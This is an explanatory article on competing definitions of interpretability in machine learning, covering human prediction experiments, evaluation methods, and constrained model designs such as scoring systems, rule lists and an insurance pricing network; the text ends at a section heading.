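# What makes a definition of interpretability useful for designing machine learning models

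## Why the definition of interpretability is disputed

A machine learning model is interpretable if a person can understand its workings or outputs. A doctor, a bank or a regulator who relies on a model may need to know why it gave a particular answer, and an engineer who finds a fault needs to know where to look. Few people object to making models interpretable, but researchers disagree about what "understand" means. Their definitions differ in which models count as interpretable and how to test them, and some don't require a test.

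### What a trained model is, and why people struggle to follow one

A trained model is a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, a computer has set from examples. In supervised learning, the most common approach, engineers collect inputs with their correct outputs, such as CT scans each labelled with whether it shows a tumour. A training algorithm uses these examples to produce a function that predicts the output for new inputs. The function f takes an input z and has parameters θ. Training searches for the θ that makes the error L(f(z; θ), y) as small as possible over the examples, where y is the correct output.

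That search does not favour functions that a person could follow. A formula that adds a few points for age and a few for blood pressure may be readable anyway, but a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic units, seldom is. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the company's researchers design the rules of training, not the behaviour that emerges, and that the result is "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Size adds to the difficulty. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Reading them at one per second would take almost 89,000 years and would not reveal what any of them did.

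A model with low error can also have a serious fault. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients' death rate low. The paper's later magazine version adds a simpler example. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a collection of pictures, an image classifier may learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it will score well even on pictures held back for testing.

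Some researchers restrict a model's structure before training so that people can follow the trained model, which might be a short list of if-then rules or a formula with five terms. Such a model is interpretable by design. Others train whichever model predicts best, then produce a post-hoc explanation of its behaviour. The explanation may be a sentence, a set of similar past cases, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output.

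Post-hoc explanation lets the developer keep the model's full accuracy, but the explanation is separate from the computation it describes, and the two can disagree. Lipton warns that a saliency map describes the model's behaviour around only one input, and may change a great deal when a single pixel moves. He also cites a game-playing system in which one model chose the moves and another learned to produce explanations like those of human players. These explanations could sound plausible and still misdescribe how the system chose. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses "interpretable" only for models built to be understood and "explainable" for opaque models explained post hoc, but that most of the field uses the two words interchangeably.

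### Lipton's argument about the missing definition

By 2016, papers often described models as interpretable without defining the word. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on the meaning but nobody had written it down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". In the literature, he found that some authors wanted interpretability as a basis for trust, while others wanted it to discover causes, check for discrimination or get more information out of a model. The technical properties they called interpretable varied just as widely. He concluded that the term was ill-defined and set out to distinguish the ideas it was being used for.

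Simulatability is the strictest of these definitions. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton concluded from this that linear models, rule lists and decision trees, the usual examples of interpretable models, are not interpretable in themselves. A very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Simulatability is also ambiguous, because it could apply to the whole model or to a single prediction, and a tree can be enormous while any single prediction uses only a short path through it.

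A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, one node of a decision tree might stand for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with obscure inputs is not decomposable, and apparent meanings can be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

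Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, not the model it produces. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Lipton could find no comparable guarantee for deep networks. The last item on his list is post-hoc explanation, which he says is the only one that people satisfy. People explain their decisions after making them, perhaps by a different process from the one that produced them, and nobody can step through the workings of a brain.

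A model can have one of these properties without another. A linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, and it then keeps its algorithmic transparency but loses its decomposability. The claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks is therefore true if it refers to algorithmic transparency but doubtful if it refers to decomposability. Lipton recommended that anyone who calls a model interpretable fix a specific definition. They can show transparency directly, but if they claim that a post-hoc explanation makes the model interpretable, they should state an objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it.

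That remedy does not require the field to settle on one meaning. It also points to a possibility missing from the original dilemma. A word can cover several properties, each clear enough by itself, and do little harm as long as writers say which one they mean.

### Three levels of testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability loosely, as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". It focuses more on how researchers support their claims that a model is interpretable. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They did not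 dismiss this notion, since human judgement is the right sort of evidence, but it cannot settle whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also argued that many systems don't need to be interpretable. A postal sorting machine doesn't, because its errors matter little or because long use has shown that it works. The need arises when designers cannot state everything they want as a formula. A bank, for example, may want fair loan decisions but be unable to write down a complete test of fairness. This is close to Lipton's view that people ask for interpretability when low error on test data is a poor match for what they want. The link between interpretability and goals that are hard to formalise also suggests why interpretability itself is hard to define.

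They proposed three levels of testing. An application-grounded evaluation uses real experts on a real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers should watch doctors diagnose with it and compare how much it helps them with how much explanations written by other people do. This level provides the most direct evidence and is the most expensive.

A human-grounded evaluation keeps the essence of the task but simplifies it enough for lay people to do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They might also work out what change to the input would produce a different output.

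A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a proxy, such as the number of features a model uses, and tries to improve it. Doshi-Velez and Kim said a proxy is worth optimising only after tests with people have shown that it tracks understanding. In general, they wanted the test to match the claim, so a paper about helping clinicians needs clinicians or a closely related experiment, while a paper about a better algorithm for finding short rule lists may need neither.

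Most papers on explainable or interpretable AI do not test their claims with people. Suh and colleagues searched Scopus and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people, and after reading these, the team counted 128 that had run one, or 0.7% of the total. This figure is probably too low, because the search would have missed papers that mentioned a user study only in the body or described it in unusual words. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had evaluated with users. Some of the tests were also weak, with several papers only asking participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no.

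### The charge that the research is ill-posed

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) makes the more radical claim that interpretability research is ill-posed, because the field has no agreed formal definition and its existing definitions give no general principles for designing a model. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) repeats this claim and criticizes specific earlier work, including that of Lipton and of Doshi-Velez and Kim.

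In mathematics, "ill-posed" has an exact meaning. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (Schönlieb and Shumaylov, 2025) gives the standard definition, which is due to Jacques Hadamard. A problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data. Otherwise it is ill-posed. An example is solving y = Au for u, where y is a list of measurements, A is a known matrix, and u is the vector of unknowns. If there are more measurements than unknowns, noise may leave no u that fits them all. If there are fewer, infinitely many may fit.

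Instability is less obvious, but two equations can show it. If a + b = 2 and a + 1.001b = 2, then a is 2 and b is 0. If the last number changes from 2 to 2.001, an error of 0.05%, both a and b become 1. *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Almasy, 2009) explains that mathematicians can often secure existence and uniqueness by enlarging or narrowing the set of admissible solutions, and can restore stability by adding prior knowledge, such as that the solution is smooth.

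*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) states the designer's problem as ordinary training with a condition attached: minimise L(f(z; θ), y) over θ, such that f is "interpretable" for h, the target user (the person, group or system that has to understand the model). The paper uses "ill-posed" loosely for this problem, which is more underspecified than ill-posed in Hadamard's sense. Nobody can yet ask whether it has a solution, or only one, because "interpretable" has not been defined. Replacing that word with "has at most five non-zero weights" would make the problem ordinary mathematics, but someone would still have to establish that h understands five-weight models.

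The complaint that interpretability is poorly defined combines three distinct objections. Lipton objected that the word has no single meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim were troubled that researchers do not, or cannot, test whether a model is interpretable. The objection most distinctive of Barbiero's group is that someone who accepts an existing definition still does not know what kind of model to design.

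A definition of interpretability can avoid one problem and still have another. "A model is interpretable if its users can predict its output" is reasonably clear and suggests an experiment, but it doesn't help an engineer choose an architecture. "A model is interpretable if it has at most five rules" specifies exactly what to build, but people may not understand the resulting model.

The complaint about design is only partly fair to Doshi-Velez and Kim. Once experiments with people have validated a proxy, a designer has a target to optimise, and they described that step as an optimisation problem. But they did not offer a way to deduce the target from the definition without first running the experiments. So the disagreement is partly about where design rules should come from. Barbiero and colleagues want to derive them from stated premises about the user, and their 2025 proposal starts from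 the idea that a model is interpretable when it and its user reach the same results from the same inputs. Others doubt that a single formula can be found, including Murphy (2023), who denies that a universal mathematical definition will ever exist.

The two sides of a related debate use "actionable" to mean different things. Barbiero's group calls a definition actionable if one can derive from it how to build an interpretable model and how to test whether a given model is interpretable. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call a research finding actionable if it leads someone to a decision, outside interpretability research, that they would not otherwise have made. They grade such work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well experiments support the action's value.

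Both findings and definitions can be called actionable, and either can exist without the other. A doctor who notices that the pneumonia model treats asthma as protective can keep the model out of the emergency room without needing a definition of interpretability. An engineer could follow an actionable definition exactly and still produce a model that never changes anyone's decision.

### Five questions to ask of a definition

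The three complaints and the dependence on a target user lead to five questions that one can ask about any definition of interpretability, a model built from it, or an experiment that tests it.

1. Whom must the model be understandable to? Barbiero and colleagues allow the target user to be an expert, a group of people, an idealised reasoner or another AI system. A formula that a statistician takes in at a glance may mean nothing to a patient.

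2. How does anyone test it? The answer may be an experiment with users, a measured proxy or a mathematical proof, and each supports a different claim.

3. What does the definition rule out? If every model satisfies it, it cannot guide a choice between them. Simulatability does exclude something, namely any model too large for a person to work through, and that includes large decision trees.

4. What should a designer build? A useful answer names a structure, a constraint or a quantity to minimise during training.

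5. Does the result hold on unseen inputs? A user may agree with a model on every training example and part company with it on the next case. Checking every case is hopeless even for tiny inputs: a picture of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, can take about 1.3 × 10^30 forms, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need some 40 trillion years. Barbiero and colleagues therefore distinguish between a penalty applied during training, which encourages the desired property without guaranteeing it, and a restriction built into the model's architecture, which can secure the property for every input.

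## Defining interpretability by whether people can predict the model

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) called a method interpretable to the degree that a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. This definition suggests an obvious experiment, in which researchers show people how a model works, give them new inputs, and record how often and how fast they predict the model's output correctly. Biran and Cotton (2017) instead required that a person can understand the model's operations, and Miller (2019) required that a person can understand the cause of a decision.

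A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Someone who waits at the same traffic light every morning may predict its changes well without knowing anything about the circuit that controls it. An engineer who understands every multiplication in a neural network usually can't predict its output. An applicant who learns that a bank's model rejected her loan because of two missed payments knows the cause of that decision, but may not be able to predict what the model would decide for her neighbour.

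Only the definition based on prediction specifies a measurement. It is looser than Lipton's simulatability because it accepts a correct prediction reached by any method, while Lipton's requires a person to work through every calculation. Researchers now also use "simulatability" in the looser sense, to mean how well a person can work out a model's output from its input.

*ConSim* (2025) divides such a test into three phases. Participants first read a description of the task, perhaps with a general explanation of the model. They then study examples with the model's outputs. Finally, they predict its outputs on new examples, and their score is the share they get right. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which people predict the output for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, in which they see one case and predict what the model would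 do if the input changed. *ReShap* (2026) tested whether people could predict a model "correctly and efficiently" by recording both their accuracy and their response times. Fifty people looked at situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, together with a decision tree that plays it, and worked out which move the tree would choose.

### The apartment-price experiments

People usually want to predict a model for a further purpose, such as knowing when to trust it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether being able to predict a model helps people know when to trust it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants used a model to help them estimate the sale prices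 of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. The model used either all eight or only bathrooms and floor area. Some participants saw its formula, and others saw only its output. The two-feature formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

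A one-bathroom apartment of 1,000 square feet would therefore have a predicted price of $1,090,000. The researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions agreed on almost every apartment in the study. Any difference in the groups' behavior had to come from the way the model was presented.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one for each version of the model and one with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants who had a model went through twelve new apartments. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price.

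As Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model. An unplanned analysis found that people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at it, behind even those who saw none of the model's workings.

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to accept its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula deviated from its predictions about as much as those who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. They reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reliably recur in the second experiment.

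The last two apartments had odd layouts, and the formula overpriced them because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. The researchers invented the other, a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at $1,516,000. People who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's excessive price for the invented apartment than people who could not. For the real one, the researchers found no significant difference in how far the groups departed from the model's price.

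A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave nearly the same results. In the third, a thousand people instead priced all twelve apartments before hearing of the model, and then revised their estimates. This let the researchers calculate a "weight of advice", |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is a person's first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. People again gave no significantly greater weight to the simple visible model than to the complex hidden one. This time, though, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

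The fourth experiment, with 800 people, explored why. Half the participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no warning, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's bad prices, as before, than people who did not see it, but among those who were warned the difference was not significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers on the screen kept people from noticing the unusual combination. People in the third experiment had already looked at each apartment without those numbers.

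Learning to predict a model may also make people worse at catching its errors, because they come to share them. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had learned the two-feature formula gave estimates close to the model's before seeing its prediction. They seem to have adopted its prices per bathroom and per square foot as their own. But the fourth experiment did not ask anyone to predict the model, and the harm still appeared, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

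### If prediction does not improve decisions

The experiments confirm that the simple visible model was more interpretable by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's definition, and they did not claim that interpretability would improve people's decisions. But defending the definition this way removes one of the main reasons for wanting such a model. A hospital that buys a model its doctors can predict would still need separate evidence that they treat patients better with it.

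Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude more broadly that researchers cannot change or measure interpretability directly. They can change the number of features or hide the formula, and measure whether people predict, follow or correct the model. Each change may affect each ability differently. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations (2020)* supports this view. It found that the number of features in the explanation had no detectable effect on how well participants could tell which of two models was more accurate.

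The researchers acknowledge that the apartment experiments tested only one kind of model, on one task, with lay participants. Experts might have coped better with the long formula. The researchers also benefited from seeing the formula themselves. They noticed that it added a large amount for each bathroom, and used this to invent apartments that the model would misprice. So the experiments are evidence against showing lay people a formula and expecting them to catch errors case by case, but they don't show that visible workings are useless to an engineer searching for faults. And if field workers have to apply a decision rule themselves, they must be able to work out its output.

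Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, call prediction a minimal requirement. They argue that an explanation that does not help people predict a model in a controlled test is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice, and that one that does help may still not improve them. This seems reasonable for explanations of how a model works, but other information can improve decisions without helping people predict the model. The warning about unusual layouts, for example, improved people's estimates even though it contained no information about the model.

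### Whether a correct prediction shows understanding

Baer and colleagues' experiment also shows that people can predict a model without being able to describe it correctly. Their 200 participants saw jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. A peak at a certain place made a curve an A and a valley there made it a B, but random peaks and valleys of similar size hid the place. A coloured overlay marked the place, and the researchers set its accuracy at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They simulated the AI so that they would know the true rule.

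After twenty practice curves, participants in the four groups correctly predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the labels on twenty new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Many stayed near chance even with perfect overlays. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, only 14 of the 51 people who saw those overlays named the peaks and valleys, and some participants who had predicted well described the wrong pattern. Those participants may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. If they had not learned it, they met the 2016 definition but not those of 2017 and 2019.

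People can also greatly overestimate how well they understand a model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict how GPT-4, an older language model, would answer follow-ups to a question it had already answered. When the volunteers could also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A persuasive but irrelevant detail sometimes led a participant to abandon a correct prediction. The explanations would have looked very successful if the test had only asked people whether they understood the model.

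The form of an explanation also affects how well people can predict a model, and no form is best in every case. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict the outputs of neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms. Participants learned either the weights of a linear model or the rules of a decision tree, each of which approximated the network. On wine, with the explanation off the screen, people who had learned weights were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 63.9% for people who had learned rules. On mushrooms, with the explanation in view, people who had learned rules were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for weights. The researchers think rules did better there partly because the mushroom data fit a linear model less well. When participants had to change one property of a wine so that the network would reverse its answer, only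 43.6% of attempts succeeded with weights and 26.8% with rules.

These figures probably overstate how well the explanations work, because the team turned away another 300 people who had failed a simple comprehension check. The remaining participants could already read a table of weights or a tree. For a designer, the lesson is that "decision trees are more interpretable than linear models" may be true for one dataset and task but not for another.

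Because experiments with people are slow, some researchers use language models to make the predictions. But language models can predict many of a classifier's outputs without any information about the classifier, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Given only a description of the classification task and the names of the classes, the language models predicted more than 70% of the outputs on several datasets. The researchers had chosen test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the language models had to predict at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

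Replacing the class names with neutral labels did not solve the problem, because the most successful "explanation" was then one that revealed which label stood for which class. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline that real explanations have to beat. Experiments with people need the same kind of control, because a participant who knows the subject may predict a good model just by giving the right answer. Language models are also doubtful substitutes for people. In the study by Hong and Roth, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched those of the human participants only about 60% of the time.

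### Choosing a model by how quickly people can predict it

A designer could use such experiments while choosing a model, instead of running one at the end. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, developed a way to do this. The team, which included Doshi-Velez and Kim, searched for the model M that maximises

p(X | M) · p(M)

where X is the data. The first factor is high when the model is accurate. The second is a prior, a preference among models that does not come from the data. Designers often choose a prior that favours something easy to count, such as few features. Lage's team based theirs on how long people take to predict a model's output. Each input scores the maximum time allowed minus the average time people need, or zero if they exceed the maximum, and p(M) is proportional to the average score over inputs. With a maximum of 60 seconds, a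 decision tree that takes people 20 seconds would score 40, and one that takes them 45 seconds would score 15.

Testing every possible model with people would be too expensive, so the researchers first trained 500 decision trees on each of several datasets and kept the accurate ones. They then tested one tree with people, used the result to estimate how long people would take with similar trees, and chose the next tree to test. They repeated this for ten rounds, with eight questions in each.

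They also compared four common substitutes for human testing: the number of nodes in a tree, the number of features it uses, the average length of the path to an answer, and the number of different features on that path. The best tree by one measure could rank very low by another. In the tests with people, the search moved towards trees with few nodes and short paths on a mushroom dataset, but towards trees with few features on census data. A designer who had chosen one measure in advance could have picked the wrong tree for one of the two tasks.

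The evidence for that last finding is weak. Only seven people took part in the census experiment and nine in the mushroom experiment, all of them machine learning researchers, and the differences in response time were not statistically significant. In an earlier pilot on Mechanical Turk, the average response times for two quite different trees were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, and times varied too much between people to distinguish the trees. The score also ignores the word "correctly" in the 2016 definition, since a fast wrong answer counts as much as a fast right one. This probably did little harm here because participants' accuracy was above 85% throughout, but it could with a harder model.

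### Measuring how much an explanation helps a target model

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, dropped the requirement that the user be a person. Their user is a "target model", which may be a person but may also be a linear model or a decision tree. An explanation procedure passes it information, usually drawn from a more complex model, and the researcher checks whether it then does its task better. The procedure is δ-interpretable (delta-interpretable) if

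e(M′) ≤ δ · e(M)

where M is the target model before it receives the information, M′ is the same model afterwards, and e is the expected error. A smaller δ is better, and a δ of 0.5 means that the error has at least halved. M′ must also belong to the same class of models as M. A linear model has to stay linear, so a procedure that reports how pairs of variables interact gives it nothing it can use.

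A second condition concerns robustness. The researcher tests both versions of the target model on an ordinary sample, T, and on an altered one, R, which may contain noise or deliberately misleading inputs. The procedure is (δ, γ)-interpretable if it meets the first condition on the ordinary sample and also

e_R(M′) − e_T(M′) ≤ γ · (e_R(M) − e_T(M))

Each side contains the extra error that the alteration causes. If γ is below 1, the alteration adds less error to the informed model than it did to the original.

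Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, give an example with artificial data. A linear classifier was right on 76.6% of cases, and a more complex method, which classifies each case by its nearest neighbours, was right on 85.6%. The researchers used the complex method's confidence in each training example to set that example's weight, then retrained the linear classifier, which raised its accuracy to 78.2%. Its error fell from 0.234 to 0.218, so δ is 0.218 / 0.234, or about 0.93. When they flipped 10% of the labels, the original classifier's accuracy fell to 71.0% and the retrained one's to 72.2%. The extra error was 0.056 for the original and 0.060 for the retrained one, so γ is about 1.07, which means retraining made the classifier slightly more fragile.

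This definition did lead to a method that people could implement. An engineer in a semiconductor factory preferred decision trees to a far more accurate neural network. Dhurandhar and colleagues kept the decision tree but weighted its training examples by the network's confidence, which raised the tree's accuracy from 74.3% to 77.1%, a δ of 0.89.

But δ measures how much a procedure helps, and a procedure can help without improving understanding. Giving a linear model more training data could lower its error without explaining anything. A student with an answer key would make no errors, giving a perfect δ of zero, but might learn nothing about the subject. The definition also excludes very little, because almost any procedure has some δ. Dhurandhar and colleagues accept this, and describe a procedure that increases the error as "interpretable but bad". δ can rank procedures for one target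 and one task, but someone still has to decide which value is good enough.

The ranking also depends on how accurate people are without help. One comparison used an earlier study in which 47 students diagnosed diseases with the help of rules. Students were right 97% of the time with one format and 82% with another, which gives δ values of 0.06 and 0.36. Both values assume that the students would have scored 50% by guessing without the rules. Nobody had measured their accuracy without the rules, and if some already knew a little medicine, both values are too low.

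### Testable definitions that leave the design open

Some earlier definitions of interpretability could be tested. By 2018 researchers had an experiment for prediction, a search procedure that used the results, and a formula that applied to people and machines. Still, Barbiero's group has some grounds for complaining that definitions do not lead to designs. Lage's method ranks models the designer has already trained, and a preference for short paths on mushroom data did not carry over to census data. Dhurandhar's method improves a linear model or a tree, but the designer has to know beforehand that the user can understand that kind of model.

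A test on eight questions or twelve apartments estimates how well people predict a model on similar cases, but unusual cases may be the ones that matter. In the first apartment experiment, people who could not see the formula assumed that the model would allow for the strange layouts, and guessed prices well below the ones it gave. More test questions would make the estimate for ordinary apartments more precise, but they would not reveal this kind of misunderstanding unless someone thought to include a case such as a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Inference equivariance, the 2025 definition from Barbiero and colleagues, states the agreement between user and model as an equation, which one might prove instead of checking on a sample.

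## Defining interpretability by limits on the model's form

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) defines an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. This definition limits what the designer may build rather than setting a test for the finished model. A constraint might limit the number of terms, require whole-number weights, or allow predicted risk only to rise with blood pressure. Rudin thinks there can never be a single definition because the right constraints differ between domains.

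That may sound like giving up on a definition. But once a hospital has chosen its constraints, the designer has a precise problem to solve. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put it in a general form, which in the notation used so far is

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(zᵢ), yᵢ) + C · P(f)

over the models f that satisfy the constraints. The first part is the average error on n training examples. P(f) is a penalty for something that makes the model harder to understand, such as its number of terms, and C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to reduce it.

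Suppose the penalty is the number of terms and C is 0.01. A model with five terms that is wrong on 20% of the examples scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A model with three terms that is wrong on 21% scores 0.24, so the computer selects it. If the smaller model were wrong on 23%, it would score 0.26, and the computer would select the larger one. Each extra term has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to avoid raising the score.

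### A medical score

Doctors have long used scoring systems, which are short lists of conditions worth a few points each. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 more |
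| Female | −6 |

A patient who scores above 1 screens positive. A woman of 52 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 33 scores 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, so she screens negative. If her body mass index rose to 41, she would score 2 and screen positive. A doctor can calculate the score without a computer and can see that gaining weight never lowers it.

Choosing the points in a scoring system is much harder than adding them up. If each weight must be a whole number from −10 to 10, ten conditions allow 21^10 combinations, or about 17 trillion. Fitting ordinary weights and then rounding them is easier, but it can ruin the model. For example, twenty conditions with weights of 0.3 could together add 6 points, but rounding would turn all of those weights into zero. Rudin and colleagues therefore recommend searching for the best whole-number weights directly. In 2021 the best methods took up to an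 hour on a few thousand cases with tens of variables. One of these methods produced a score that intensive care units use to decide on treatment for critically ill patients.

### A rule list and its opaque rival

Courts in the United States use a commercial product called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can require more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a rival that anyone could read. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

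1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises the share of training cases that a rule list misclassifies plus a fixed penalty for each rule. It builds lists one rule at a time and abandons any beginning that cannot lead to the best list. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the best complete list so far scores 0.36. If two opening rules misclassify 35% of the cases, every list that starts with them will score at least 0.37, so the algorithm can skip them all. Once it has examined or excluded every possible list, it has proved that no list made from the available conditions scores better on the training data.

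The proof does not cover new cases, so Angelino and colleagues also tested the method on data held back from training. On records from Broward County, Florida, its rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS. This is a good argument against paying for COMPAS but a weaker one for relying on the rule lists, since matching COMPAS does not show that either is accurate enough to decide who gets bail. Angelino and colleagues caution against using their models to guide policy, because the models are predictive, not causal, and do not account for the different harms of wrongly predicting an arrest and wrongly ruling one out.

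COMPAS is also an odd example of a complex model. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that its documentation suggests the model would be interpretable if the company published it. CORELS performed as well as random forests, which is a more relevant comparison because random forests combine the votes of many decision trees and are too large for anyone to follow.

A short list has practical advantages even when accuracy is equal. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three. A reader can also find the list's oddities, and a defence lawyer could question them. For example, the list predicts an arrest for a woman of 21 with two prior offences but not for a woman of 20 with three.

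### An insurance model built from a list of requirements

Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, applied Rudin's approach to neural networks. They define an interpretable pricing model as one that follows domain-specific requirements so that people can easily understand cause and effect within it. They then list six requirements and give each one a counterpart in the model or its training:

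| Requirement | How the designer meets it |
|---|---|
| Show the effect of each factor exactly | Give each factor its own small network, whose output is a curve |
| Show how factors interact | Give each selected pair its own network, whose output is a heat map |
| Rank the factors by importance | Measure how much each curve varies across the data |
| Use few terms | Select factors, then pairs, then retrain the model |
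| Respect known directions of effect | Restrict the curve so that it can only rise, or only fall |
| Avoid jagged effects | Penalise sharp bends during training |

The model adds the outputs of the small networks together:

log(expected claims) = β + Σ sᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

where β is a constant, each s is the curve for one factor and each h is the map for a pair. (The full version also adjusts for how long each policy ran.) Nobody has to understand the weights inside a small network, because the curve shows everything that network can do. A network that mixed all the factors together would have no such picture.

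Of the last two requirements, monotonicity and smoothness, the model guarantees only monotonicity. Insurers expect drivers with a worse claims record to make more claims. For that factor, Laub and colleagues replaced the small network with a row of values joined by straight lines, and required that no value be lower than the one before. If a training step produces 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, a correction replaces the middle two with 0.35 each, the nearest values that obey the rule. The curve then rises or stays level everywhere, including for drivers unlike any in the data. Training only penalizes a lack of smoothness, so it doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. In tests on artificial data, the curves were too smooth when there was little noise and too jagged when there was a lot.

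The researchers used data on 163,212 Belgian motor policies, and their model kept seven factors and five pairs of factors. They measured error by how improbable the actual claim numbers in a test set were under the model, so lower is better. Their model scored 0.3788, compared with 0.3795 for an ordinary neural network, 0.3798 for boosted trees (another opaque method) and 0.3803 for the linear model that insurers traditionally use. The improvement over the neural network is only 0.2%, on a single split of the data, but the restrictions evidently did not increase the error.

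The work of Laub and colleagues is the strongest counterexample to the complaint by Barbiero and colleagues that existing definitions give a designer no principles to work from. Laub and colleagues began with a definition and derived an architecture, a training objective and a selection procedure from its requirements. They compiled the requirements from the research literature and from older pricing models that actuaries already considered interpretable, rather than deriving them. Barbiero's group wants to derive such requirements too, and its later work tries to do so from symmetries. Laub and colleagues count a model as interpretable once it meets their requirements, and they did not test whether actuaries or customers understood the curves.

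### Why a simple model may be as accurate as a complex one

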